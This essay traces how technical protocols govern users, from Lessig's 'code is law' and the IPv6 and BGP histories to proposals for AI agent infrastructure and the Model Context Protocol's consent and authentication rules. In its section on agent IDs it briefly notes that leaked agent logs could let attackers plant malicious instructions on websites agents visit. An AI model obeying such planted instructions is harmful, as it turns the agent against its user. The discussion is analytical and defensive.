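# Protocol Politics: Technical Protocols as Governance, from the Internet to AI Agents

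## How a protocol can act as a rule: Lessig, Galloway, DeNardis and the case of internet addresses

Protocol politics is the idea that technical protocols, such as those that run the internet, work as rules for the people who use them. A protocol's design affects what people can do on a network, whether anyone can identify them, and which organisations hold power over it, often without a vote or a law. The idea took shape in the late 1990s and the 2000s. Its best-known statements come from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the media theorist Alexander Galloway and Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance whose 2009 book is titled *Protocol Politics*. The idea has had a new application since 2024, when companies began to write protocols for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions for a user, such as buying goods online.

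### What protocols do

A protocol is a shared set of rules for how systems format and exchange data. A standard is a specification that many parties follow, either because a standards body approved it or because enough of them adopted it. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, note that the distinction is unclear in practice, since a protocol often becomes a standard through wide use alone.

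Loading a single web page takes several protocols. When someone types example.org into a browser, the browser looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that maps names to numerical addresses. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries the request across networks in small packets, each labelled with its source and destination addresses. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order at the far end and resends any that went missing. The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) sets the form of the request and the reply. TCP and IP are usually written together as TCP/IP.

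No one is required to use these protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body whose leaders are appointed by a randomly drawn committee, maintains most internet protocols but cannot fine anyone for ignoring its documents. People follow them mostly because of the network effect, in which a protocol becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A computer running a protocol that no other computer uses can't communicate with any of them, however good the protocol is. The same effect produces lock-in, in which a widely adopted protocol is hard to leave even when a better one exists. Bucknall and colleagues observe that whoever defines the specification therefore has a good deal of power over everyone who builds on or uses it, even without formal authority.

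### Lessig: code as a regulator

Lessig (1998), in *The Laws of Cyberspace*, identified four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Law threatens punishment after the fact, social norms work through other people's disapproval, and the market works through price. Architecture is the world as people find it. For example, a wall blocks the view, and a library without a ramp keeps out someone in a wheelchair. Online, the architecture is software and hardware, which is what Lessig meant by the slogan "code is law".

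Lessig's four constraints on behaviour depend on one another, as his example of children and pornography shows. A child can hardly pass for an adult in a shop, so the law, the shopkeeper's scruples and the price of the magazine can all help keep pornography from children. A website in 1995 had no comparable way to recognise a child, because TCP/IP delivers packets between addresses without supplying information about who is at the keyboard or what the packets contain. The network therefore lacked what Lessig calls regulability, which is how far anyone can regulate behaviour on it and depends on whether they can identify people and content.

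Many of Lessig's contemporaries thought the internet was hard to regulate by nature. On Lessig's reading, the US Supreme Court assumed the same in 1997, when it struck down a statute against online indecency because keeping children out would have burdened adult speakers and listeners too much, given how the network then worked. Lessig thought this was plainly wrong, and cited two campus networks as proof. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a wall jack and use the internet anonymously. The provost, a free-speech scholar, had approved this when the technicians asked. Harvard admitted only machines that members of the university had registered, and could trace what each machine did. Both networks ran on TCP/IP, but Harvard had added another layer on top of it.

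Identification can be added to the internet in ways that reveal more or less about a person. Lessig's *On liberty in cyberspace*, an essay from just after his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, compared two designs for a digital certificate. A driver's licence shows a police officer the holder's name, age and address, because a card has no simpler way to tie the permission to the person. Software can avoid this with a "least-revealing-means" design, which lets someone prove to a website that they are over 18 without disclosing anything else. Under "one-card-shows-all", a lawyer who wants to prove membership of the profession also discloses a home address and an age. Both designs make online behaviour easier to regulate, but the second gives up much more privacy. Designers of IDs for AI agents face the same choice. Lessig expected programmers to leave privacy out unless customers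 asked for it or the law required it, and concluded that the public should test code against constitutional values, as it does statutes.

### Galloway: control without a centre

Lessig feared that control would be added to a free network, whereas Galloway (2004), in *Protocol*, held that control was the network's founding principle. He described protocol as "how technological control exists after decentralization", in a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Galloway on Protocol*. He was responding to a common view at the time that nobody controls a system without a headquarters. The comparison is with a road system, where drivers choose their own routes but still stop at red lights and keep between the white lines without a dispatcher telling them to.

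Galloway describes two opposed machines, one that distributes control among independent points and one that concentrates it in a strict hierarchy. Ordinary use of the internet needs both. TCP/IP distributes control, since any two computers can exchange packets without going through a central point. DNS concentrates it, because domain names form a tree and a single root file lists who runs .com, .org and every country ending. Whoever can edit that file can make a whole branch of names unreachable for everyone who relies on the file.

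*Protological Control*, a 2012 critique by Mendoza, likened Galloway's inference to seeing someone die of a poisoned drink and concluding that liquids are poisonous. The "control" in TCP's name is feedback that gets packets to their destination. Galloway's thesis shifts the word's meaning towards domination, whereas Mendoza thought that TCP/IP had moved power from its old monopolists to users.

That criticism is fair for TCP/IP but mostly does not apply to DNS. In *IPv6*, the dissertation that preceded the book, DeNardis (2006) describes how the US Commerce Department oversaw ICANN, the Californian corporation that administers names and addresses, and how it promised to phase out this oversight but announced in 2005 that it would keep it. A United Nations summit that November did not change the arrangement, and the oversight lasted until 2016. Mendoza's advice to ask what each protocol does,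 who owns it and how they manage it is more useful than any thesis about protocol in general. DeNardis had already asked such questions about one protocol in detail.

### DeNardis and the fight over IPv6

Devices need addresses to exchange data over the internet. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol from the early 1980s, made each address 32 bits long, which allows 2³², or 4,294,967,296, addresses. By 1990 engineers could see that these might run out, though not for everyone at once, because American institutions had come first and taken large blocks. As late as March 1993, the Texan company Halliburton received more than 16 million addresses, 1/256 of the world's supply. For large American firms, a new protocol was mainly an expense. Boeing held about 1.3 million addresses, and its representative told the IETF that address depletion did not resonate with users.

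The internet protocols also had a rival family, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), developed by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the telephone administrations' standards body. Most western European governments and big vendors such as IBM and DEC supported OSI, and official US policy favored it, at least nominally. In 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, the senior technical committee alongside the IETF, proposed replacing IPv4 with OSI's addressing protocol, CLNP. IETF participants revolted, partly because the move seemed to give ISO the right to revise the internet's core protocol.

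Three candidates reached the final round in 1994. SIPP extended the existing Internet Protocol (IP) and had 64-bit addresses. TUBA replaced IP with CLNP and had 160-bit addresses. CATNIP was an attempt to merge the internet's protocols with OSI's and those of the software company Novell, and the reviewers found it unfinished. Fifteen of the seventeen reviewers came from hardware and software vendors or network providers. One represented corporate users, and none represented a government. They thought that SIPP and TUBA would both work, but they disagreed over the ownership of TUBA. One comment was that "the IETF must own TUBA" if it won. SIPP won, its addresses were lengthened to 128 bits, and it became IPv6, which allows 2¹²⁸ addresses, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

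DeNardis uses the records of the process to argue that this was politics. The two engineers in charge said they would weigh only technical requirements, but they set aside convergence with ISO as political pressure while treating the wish to keep IP as technical. DeNardis also compared two lists of criteria. The earlier list required global connectivity through IP itself, which neither TUBA nor CATNIP could offer. The final recommendation repeated nineteen criteria but left that one out. DeNardis takes the omission as a sign that the result was settled in advance and that the full list would have revealed this. That may be right, but a single omission is weak evidence of motive.

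In *Protocol Politics*, Cisco's review of the 2009 book of the same name, the consultant Tom Vest disputed the book's account of who backed which protocol. He pointed out that European network operators had been organising around TCP/IP since 1989, so Europe was hardly united behind OSI. He added that code has to run before it can become law, and OSI had trouble with this. Bucknall and colleagues describe how years of compromise between national delegations made OSI's specifications so complex that vendors struggled to build products that worked together. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI standards coordinated their work by email over TCP/IP.

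So OSI would probably have lost whatever the IETF did in 1994. The IETF's choice decided only which organisation would go on revising the internet's addressing rules, but that was still important. DeNardis describes this as "standards selection is power selection", and there is good evidence for that claim.

The IETF won, but it could not make users switch to IPv6. In 2026, 28 years after IPv6 was standardised, around half of users have it. A device with only an IPv6 address cannot talk directly to one with only an IPv4 address, so early adopters have to pay for both systems and gain little until others follow. The IETF had some warning of this, because its own 1994 scorecard rated SIPP "no" on the transition from IPv4, a worse mark than either rival got. Meanwhile, address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address, relieved much of the pressure to switch. Government programmes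 in Japan, Korea, China, India and the European Union did not overcome these obstacles, and neither did a 2003 US Defense Department order to switch by 2008.

### A privacy decision inside the address

IPv6 also contains a smaller rule that shows more directly how a format can govern people. The designers wanted computers to connect when plugged in, without any setup, so each computer had to make its own address without duplicating a neighbour's. The original scheme used the hardware address that manufacturers give every network card, which is supposedly unique in the world.

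A laptop's hardware address, such as 00-1A-2B-3C-4D-5E, is 48 bits long, but the device's half of an IPv6 address is 64. To fill the other 16 bits, the laptop splits the hardware address in the middle and inserts FF-FE, which gives 00-1A-2B-FF-FE-3C-4D-5E. It then flips the bit in the first byte that marks an identifier as globally unique, which changes 00 to 02. The result is 021a:2bff:fe3c:4d5e.

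The front half of the address comes from the local network. At home the laptop might have 2001:db8:1:1:021a:2bff:fe3c:4d5e, and in a café 2001:db8:2:7:021a:2bff:fe3c:4d5e. The back half stays the same, so any website that keeps logs can recognise the laptop in both places without a cookie or a login. In Lessig's terms this was a one-card-shows-all design, although its purpose was convenience. The laptop only needed a number that was unique on its own network, but it ended up sending a serial number to every site it visited.

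In 2001 the IETF issued an extension under which a device generates a random identifier and replaces it periodically. In 2017 it advised against building lasting identifiers from hardware addresses. The first half of the address still reveals which network the device is on, but the second half no longer links the device's activity at home to its activity at a café. IETF engineers wrote the original rule, a few lines on how to fill 64 bits, and operating systems applied it by default. Removing it required a new document from the engineers and new software from the operating system companies. A user who objected in 1999 could have lobbied either group, but only if they had known about the rule.

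### What the critics deny

Post (2000), a law professor with libertarian sympathies, reviewed Lessig's book in *What Larry Doesn't Get*. He granted, with some admiration, that code embeds values, but denied that the public must therefore choose the code collectively. He argued that the English language embeds values too, yet nobody wants a ministry to plan it. Language changes through countless separate choices, and dialects survive even though everyone gains from being widely understood. Post also questioned Lessig's premise that commerce leads to a single architecture. If many designs compete, people who care about privacy can pick one that protects it. The two had already clashed over a blocklist of internet providers that its managers considered soft on spam. Other providers could subscribe to the list or ignore it. Lessig called the people behind such lists vigilantes, while Post considered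 the list a perfectly reasonable way to make policy.

Whether Post is right seems to depend on the layer. New websites and blocklists keep appearing, and a user or provider can switch between them. The network effect is much stronger in addressing, so someone who dislikes how IPv6 forms addresses has no other internet to switch to. OSI did not survive as a working system, and the internet now runs on two versions of one protocol that are expensive to connect.

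The IPv6 story does not fit Lessig's hopes either. The IETF said openly that it should reach a technical decision without waiting for the marketplace, so market forces did not make the choice. Nor did the public deliberate about its values. Anyone could join a working group, but serious participation required expertise, English and usually an employer who paid for the time. DeNardis criticizes Lessig for romanticizing the early engineers as an open and democratic community that corporations later displaced.

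Mueller and Badiei (2019) raised a different objection in *Requiem for a Dream*, disputing the hope that engineers could secure human rights by building them into protocols. They treated rights as "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment", which no choice of format can replace. In *The Would-Be Technocracy* (2021), Badiei and Fidler criticized the opposite view as "design determinism" and asked for studies of protocols in their context.

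In 2017, a research group attached to the IETF published guidance to help engineers consider human rights in their designs. Cath, who helped write the guidance, studied its reception in *The Technology We Choose to Create* through 65 interviews and two years of fieldwork. Few engineers used it. Engineers see protocols as voluntary and think they neither can nor should prescribe how other people use them.

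The more careful defenders concede much of this. DeNardis (2016), in *Emerging Issues in Protocols and Human Rights*, told an IETF meeting that protocols are "only one component", alongside others such as market forces, national laws, implementation and users' choices. In a later draft of the human rights guidance, Grover and co-editors caution that nobody can deduce a protocol's impact from its design alone.

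Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "political" means. When Badiei and Fidler's article reached a mailing list of internet pioneers in July 2021, Andrew Sullivan of the Internet Society, speaking personally, called the early engineers' habit of sharing documents openly and trying things out a political decision. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, answered that he had thought it was good engineering. Kazemi (2021), in *A paper*, replied that the two sides meant different things by "political", and that an agreement between parties is political in the broad sense of people organising to do something. ten Oever (2019), in *Notes on networking standards and politics*, drew on 39 interviews in the same community and found no consensus, with positions ranging from "technology is value neutral" to "protocols are inherently political".

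In the message, Sullivan also made the distinction that matters most here, between saying that some protocols have politics built in and saying that all of them do and that designers must therefore use them to promote values. In terms of effects, the weak claim is that protocols have political consequences, and the strong claim is that designers can steer society through them. The hardware identifier establishes the weak claim, because it made people traceable and a change of format made them less so.

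The internet's history counts against the strong claim, and web encryption is a better test of it than IPv6 because many people wanted encryption. The IETF standardised HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, although the technology had been ready since the late 1990s. The certificates that websites needed for HTTPS cost money and were notoriously hard to install. HTTPS spread once Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and easy to get, browser makers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on all federal sites. Most people's browsing was protected only after price, software defaults and law, three of Lessig's four regulators, all favoured encryption.

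## The 2025 proposal to build infrastructure for AI agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed managing AI agents through agent infrastructure, defined as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that shape how agents interact with their surroundings and what effects they have. Browser warnings work similarly, putting pressure on unencrypted websites from the outside.

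Most research on making agents safe relies on system-level interventions, which change the AI system itself through training, prompting or filtering its training data. Chan and colleagues consider these useful but insufficient. Developers still struggle to make models resist malicious inputs, so a company may want other assurances, such as insurance or proof of who is behind an agent, before it gives agents valuable work. Training one agent well also does little to determine how agents from different developers will interact.

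Chan and colleagues compare this to road safety. Driver training changes the driver, whereas traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the road. A roundabout slows a car whatever the driver thinks of the speed limit, which makes it architecture in Lessig's sense, but a speed camera slows drivers only because a fine follows. Much of what they propose resembles the camera, since an agent's ID has no effect until somebody acts on it.

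### Nine types of infrastructure and a wrong flight

The proposal covers nine types of infrastructure, which attribute actions, shape interactions or respond to harm. One mistake can illustrate all nine. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a ticket to San José, Costa Rica, and the agent buys one to San Jose, California.

Three of the types concern attribution. Identity binding verifies the identity of a legally recognised person or organisation and links it to an agent or the agent's actions. The airline would know that a real customer was behind the booking and would have evidence that the agent was buying on that customer's behalf. An ordinary airline account already does some of this, but many online services know their users only by pseudonym, and nothing comparable exists for dealings between two agents.

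Certification provides verifiable claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how it handles sensitive data and how much its user has authorised it to do alone. Before taking payment, the airline could check whether this agent may buy tickets without the traveller's approval.

An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent, with information such as certificates attached. It identifies the instance rather than the model because many travellers may use the same model with different instructions, tools and memories. If the agent had handed the airport search to a sub-agent, an investigator could use the ID to link the two agents, and could find out whether the same instance had also booked a hotel in the wrong country. The investigator could not learn this from the airline's login records, which cover only one service.

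Another four types shape the interaction itself:

- An agent channel separates agents' traffic from everyone else's, for example through an interface built for agents. The airline's channel could require an airport code, SJO or SJC, so that the agent need not interpret a page designed for people. If a fault led thousands of agents to buy wrong tickets, the airline could close the channel and go on selling to humans.
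- An oversight layer detects actions that need review and gives someone a way to intervene. It could hold the purchase, show the traveller the word "California" and record the answer.
- Inter-agent communication consists of the rules and systems through which agents exchange messages. The airline's own agent could use it to ask which San José the traveller meant.
- A commitment device enforces a promise. An escrow service, for instance, could hold the fare until the traveller had confirmed the itinerary.

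The last two types, incident reporting and rollbacks, are for use after something has gone wrong. Incident reporting would let the traveller, the airline or an agent file a report, and would help developers or regulators sift the reports they receive. Hundreds of complaints about San José would suggest a fault in the product rather than a careless customer. A rollback would cancel the ticket and return the money, though it could not help a traveller who had already landed in California. Chan and colleagues expect some merchants to resist rollbacks, because a business cannot easily predict demand if customers can undo their orders. They add that easy refunds might make developers and users less careful, and suggest tying rollbacks to insurance with a premium or a deductible.

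### What an ID reveals

Chan and colleagues' central argument is close to Lessig's, although they do not cite him, Galloway or DeNardis. They do cite the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain on anonymity and a dissertation by Ashwin Mathew on internet routing. They argue that an agent affects the world through its interactions, so whoever restricts those interactions also restricts the harm. If airlines refused to deal with agents that lacked certain safeguards, developers would have a reason to add them even where no law required it.

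Designers of an ID scheme must also decide how much it reveals, which is the choice between Lessig's two certificate designs. Chan and colleagues stress that an identity can be bound to an agent without being made public. The airline might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while a trusted intermediary keeps the name and releases it for legal action. They leave open who could ask for the name and on what grounds.

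Designs from 2026 answer that question very differently. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China that divides the information between two bodies. A person proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, and a second body then issues a credential for each agent the person registers. The ministry can match a reference code to a name, and the second body can match the code to an agent, but neither can link an agent to a name on its own. Binding an agent to a person's identity is voluntary under current law. The division protects the traveller from an airline that tries to identify them and from a breach at either body, but not from a government that can order both to combine their records.

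By contrast, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents declare in their web requests who they are, which human they represent and what they intend to do. Websites could then limit how often an agent visits instead of blocking it. The aim is to give agents the same access as their users, but the proposal has much the same drawback as a single ID card that shows everything about its holder. An airline, for example, could learn whom an agent represents while the agent was still comparing prices.

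Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of anonymity could expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. They conclude that identity binding will not suit every use of agents. IDs also create a security risk. If the logs leaked, attackers could see which agents served valuable targets and which websites those agents visited, then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

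### Certifiers and their customers

TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and later became TrustArc, is a discouraging precedent for certificates. Chan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Connolly, Greenleaf and Waters, which found that TRUSTe claimed to verify websites' policies but often carried out no checks. They also cite Benjamin Edelman's 2009 evidence that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. Untrustworthy websites gain the most from a seal of approval, so they have the strongest motive to apply when checks are lax. The maker of an unreliable booking agent would have the same motive. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone should oversee certifiers and that certifiers should disclose their methods.

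*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a cryptographic credential that binds an agent to its developer, exact code, operator and the context in which it runs. A forger would have to fake all four together, so it would be hard for a stranger's program to pose as a well-known booking service. But the credential would not show that the genuine service can tell one San José from another. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates for properties nobody can verify would create a false sense of security.

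The companies that write the protocols also have their own interests. A business that depends on advertising might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block adverts. A dominant developer could build an ID system that does not recognise its competitors' IDs, much as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. This would make the system less useful to everyone but help keep competitors out. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has encouraged messaging services to work together, but Chan and colleagues are unsure whether similar rules could apply to agent infrastructure.

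### Lock-in and the Border Gateway Protocol

The proposal's example of lock-in is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which joins the internet's roughly 79,000 separately run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. BGP has no way to verify an announcement, so any network can claim a route to any address.

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom's attempt to block YouTube inside Pakistan cut the site off across much of the world. According to *YouTube Hijacking*, an analysis by Europe's address registry, RIPE NCC, the company announced a route at 18:47 UTC for a range of 256 addresses that included all of YouTube's web addresses. Its upstream provider, PCCW Global, passed the route on. YouTube was announcing a route for a range of 1,024 addresses that contained the same 256. Routers use the most specific route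 they have, so they chose the one for the smaller range and sent YouTube's visitors to Pakistan. Within two minutes the false route had spread as far as it would go.

YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same 256 addresses. This won back only part of the traffic, because routers now had two equally specific routes and chose between them by other rules, such as which path was shorter. Eleven minutes later, YouTube announced the block as two halves of 128 addresses, and these more specific routes took priority wherever they arrived. PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes at 21:01.

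The weakness hardly mattered when engineers standardised BGP in 1989. Mathew (2016), in *The myth of the decentralised internet*, studied the protocol through IETF documents, mailing lists and more than 30 interviews with people who built and ran the early internet. BGP then relied on the American academic network for its security. The network kept a central database of valid routes, and its operators filtered out any announcement that did not match. They also knew one another, and several told Mathew that "everybody trusted everybody". After the network passed into private hands in 1995, nobody could make companies use the database's successor. Some kept their routes out of it because the entries would have revealed their customers to competitors.

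The main remedy is for the holder of a block of addresses to sign a statement of which network may announce it, and for other networks to reject announcements that contradict the statement. European network operators were already discussing digital certificates for addresses at the time of the YouTube outage, but signed statements did not cover a majority of IPv4 routes until May 2024, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024). By June 2026 they covered two thirds (705,032 of 1,058,575), according to the *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. Coverage can rise suddenly once large companies act. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026.

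Far fewer networks check the signatures. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking and only 12.3% had full protection. Signing carries little risk for an operator, but a network that starts to reject routes may drop legitimate traffic, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Each network also bears the burden of its own checking, while everyone benefits. These figures understate the strength of verified routing, because many of the largest networks do check. Kentik finds that routes that fail the check rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

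BGPsec, a more thorough design, protects the whole path, not just its origin. Almost no networks use it, because any network on the path that has not adopted it strips out the security information. Servillo and colleagues conclude that designs operators can adopt gradually beat better designs that work only if everyone adopts them. The nine types of agent infrastructure differ in the same way. An oversight layer or a rollback helps the first traveller who has one, whereas an agent ID is useless until airlines recognise it.

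More signatures would not remove the need for trusted institutions. Mathew found that a few dozen networks hold central positions in the internet, and that their engineers repair bad routes by relying on personal trust built in professional groups. Verified routing adds another centre of control because the regional registries that allocate addresses now also vouch for routes, and some operators distrust it for that reason. Mathew concludes that institutions and working practices govern routing along with the technology, and that designers who imagine a system without centres leave its real centres open to political capture.

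Agent infrastructure would also have centres, namely whoever issues the IDs, holds the names and revokes the certificates. Chan and colleagues cite Mathew's dissertation for the YouTube outage but do not develop this point. They suggest only that specialised institutions could look after agent infrastructure, as the IETF does for internet protocols.

### What deployed agents have

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Many of its counts correspond roughly to types of agent infrastructure. Two concern working protocols: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another.

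| Type of infrastructure | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Agent IDs | 7 publish stable identifiers and address ranges; 1 signs its web requests |
| Certification | 3 have documented third-party safety testing |
| Agent channels | 20 support MCP |
| Oversight layers | 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent; 10 show detailed records of its actions |
| Inter-agent communication | 6 support A2A |
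| Incident reporting | 18 run schemes for reporting security flaws |

Even the seven agents with stable identifiers lack agent IDs in Chan and colleagues' sense, because their identifiers specify a product rather than an instance of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the one that signs its requests, and its signature lets an airline confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which traveller the agent was acting for. A further 21 of the 30 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

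Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and developers' replies and did not test the agents, so some agents may have undisclosed safeguards, and some reported safeguards may not work. Even so, they found 20 agents with MCP and only one with signed requests. Developers have been much quicker to adopt a protocol that makes their agents more capable than one that makes them identifiable.

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, found a similar imbalance in OpenClaw, a system whose users run their own agents across the open internet. Ruan derived 64 functions from Talcott Parsons's sociological theory of what a society needs, and judged that OpenClaw had at most 19% of them. It had plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and Ruan saw the same pattern in MCP, A2A and other agent protocols. The percentage means little by itself, since it depends on one author's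 yes-or-no judgements against a theory of human societies, and it ranges from 17% to 30% under other assumptions. The imbalance is more convincing because it fits what Staufer and colleagues counted in commercial products.

### Authorisation and responsibility

Even complete infrastructure would not settle who should bear the loss from the wrong flight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats two controls as foundational when agents work across organisations: IDs for individual instances, and logs of every action, message and intermediate result. With both, an investigator might establish that the traveller had allowed purchases of up to $900, that a sub-agent had turned "San José" into the airport code SJC, and that the booking agent had then paid $640, as it had permission to do.

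Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this the legal attribution gap. They argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. The traveller may have given a vague instruction, the developer may have sold a defective product, and the airline may have refused an easy correction. Deciding who is responsible takes contracts and law. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would tie every AI system to an identified legal person, and legal terms that software would check each time the system acts.

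Chan and colleagues had already accepted that identity binding does not decide liability, so the disagreement is over whether the law needs new mechanisms. Courts can handle simple cases without them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case involved one company and its own chatbot, whereas the wrong flight could involve a traveller, an agent developer, a separate model developer and an airline with its own agent. Blycha and colleagues think courts will be too slow to work out liability among so many parties at the scale on which agents operate.

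*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, more modestly, that the parties agree in advance which role is responsible for which failure, so that they don't have to find a single culprit afterwards. This works better for companies that negotiate contracts with each other than for a traveller who has clicked through three sets of standard terms.

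## The Model Context Protocol: what it requires and who can change it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used protocol for AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Until then, developers often had to write separate code to connect each AI application to each outside service. Ten applications and twenty services could need 200 connectors, whereas a shared format needs 30 implementations, one for each application and service. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

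### One tool call from start to finish

An MCP connection has three parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chatbot. A server is a program that offers tools, such as a weather lookup, and may run on the user's computer or a company's. For each server, the host runs a separate client, which carries messages between the two.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they need an umbrella in New York. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, the exchange goes roughly as follows, using the sample tool in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

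1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server's list includes one named `get_weather`, with a short description and the input it needs, which is a city name or zip code.
2. The language model reads the user's question and the list, picks the weather tool and fills in "New York".
3. The host can show the user the planned call and ask for approval.
4. The client sends the server the tool's name and the location, along with the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports.
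5. The server looks up the weather and returns a line of text: 72°F and partly cloudy.
6. The model reads the result and tells the user that they can probably leave the umbrella at home.

If the server needs more information, it can reply to step 4 with a question, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The full conversation stays with the host. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should not be able to read it or see into one another, so the weather service need not learn why the user is asking about New York.

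Before July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number for the client to repeat in every later message. The new version has no sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request. An online shop that needs to remember a customer's basket now gives the model a basket number, which the model sends back with its next call.

Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for exchanges between agents, in April 2025. An agent publishes a card listing its abilities and contact details, and other agents can then delegate tasks to it (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

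### Consent depends on the host

The software that implements MCP largely enforces the protocol's rules on format. If a client asks for a tool that does not exist, or sends a request in the wrong form, the server returns an error instead of carrying out the request.

The introduction to the Model Context Protocol specification says that hosts must obtain a user's explicit consent before running any tool or sharing the user's data with a server. This wording is not a formal requirement, because the specification follows a convention in which "must" is binding only when capitalized, and here it is in lower case. The introduction also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

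Step 4 shows why. The request contains a tool's name and a location but no evidence that the user approved the call, so the server can't tell from it whether the host asked the user. The detailed rules on tools are also only recommendations: a human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call, and applications "SHOULD" ask for confirmation.

A requirement marked "MUST" is not necessarily enforced either. Servers "MUST" check the inputs they receive and limit how often clients call their tools, but a client can't see whether a server does so. In Lessig's terms, the message format is architecture, while consent is closer to a social norm until the host's developer builds a confirmation screen. Consent then becomes architecture for the user, who can't get past the screen without answering.

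Bucknall and colleagues criticise MCP for leaving so much to developers and users. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits start local servers without checking the command in the host's settings, so an attacker who could alter those settings could run other programs. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, which would have blocked every existing local server until its developer published new paperwork. Anthropic replied that this behaviour was not a vulnerability in MCP, whose design relies on the settings being trustworthy, and that the developers of host applications were responsible for safeguards.

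### A registration method that outlived its replacement

Servers can enforce one kind of permission: access to an account. A user's calendar needs this protection, though a weather forecast may not. MCP's first version did not require authentication, because developers mostly used it for servers on their own computers. The March 2025 version kept authorisation optional but introduced OAuth, a widely used system that lets a person give one program access to an account at another service without sharing a password.

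With OAuth, a developer usually registers a program with the service in advance. This is impractical for MCP, where any client may need to contact a server its developer has never heard of. The specification therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client registers itself automatically on first contact. This was convenient for clients but left difficult security work to server developers, who often lacked the expertise to do it correctly.

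Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, of which 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found flaws in dynamic registration in 115 of them (96.6%). Many of the flaws they found could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over a user's account.

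All 119 servers tested used dynamic registration, because Zhou and colleagues could not automate tests of servers without it. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well have been more secure. The 96.6% therefore does not apply to MCP servers in general, but it is strong evidence that developers who adopted dynamic registration usually made mistakes with it.

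In November 2025, the maintainers of MCP recommended a replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents. The client gives the service a web address where its developer has published a document listing the client's name and the addresses where the service may send authorisation codes. The service fetches this document and checks the request against it. The document identifies an application, such as a chatbot, but not the user or the running instance, so it identifies less than the agent ID Chan and colleagues proposed.

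The old method remained as a fallback for services that had not upgraded. In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated it, which means that they advise against new uses. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, a future version will remove it, and a new policy guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. Until then, the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows clients to use it when a service supports nothing better. Although MCP was less than two years old, its main software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month, and removing the old method at once would have cut off the services that still relied on it.

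### The maintainers and the foundation

Since July 2025, anyone has been able to propose a change to MCP by submitting a Specification Enhancement Proposal (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Six core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on these proposals. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The governance rules describe the lead maintainer role with an open-source term, "Benevolent Dictator for Life". If one lead maintainer leaves, the other appoints a successor.

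Maintainers hold their positions as individuals and keep them if they change jobs. The Model Context Protocol's founding governance proposal presents this as a way to prevent any single organisation from capturing the project. But Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in the project's leadership works for one of eight companies.

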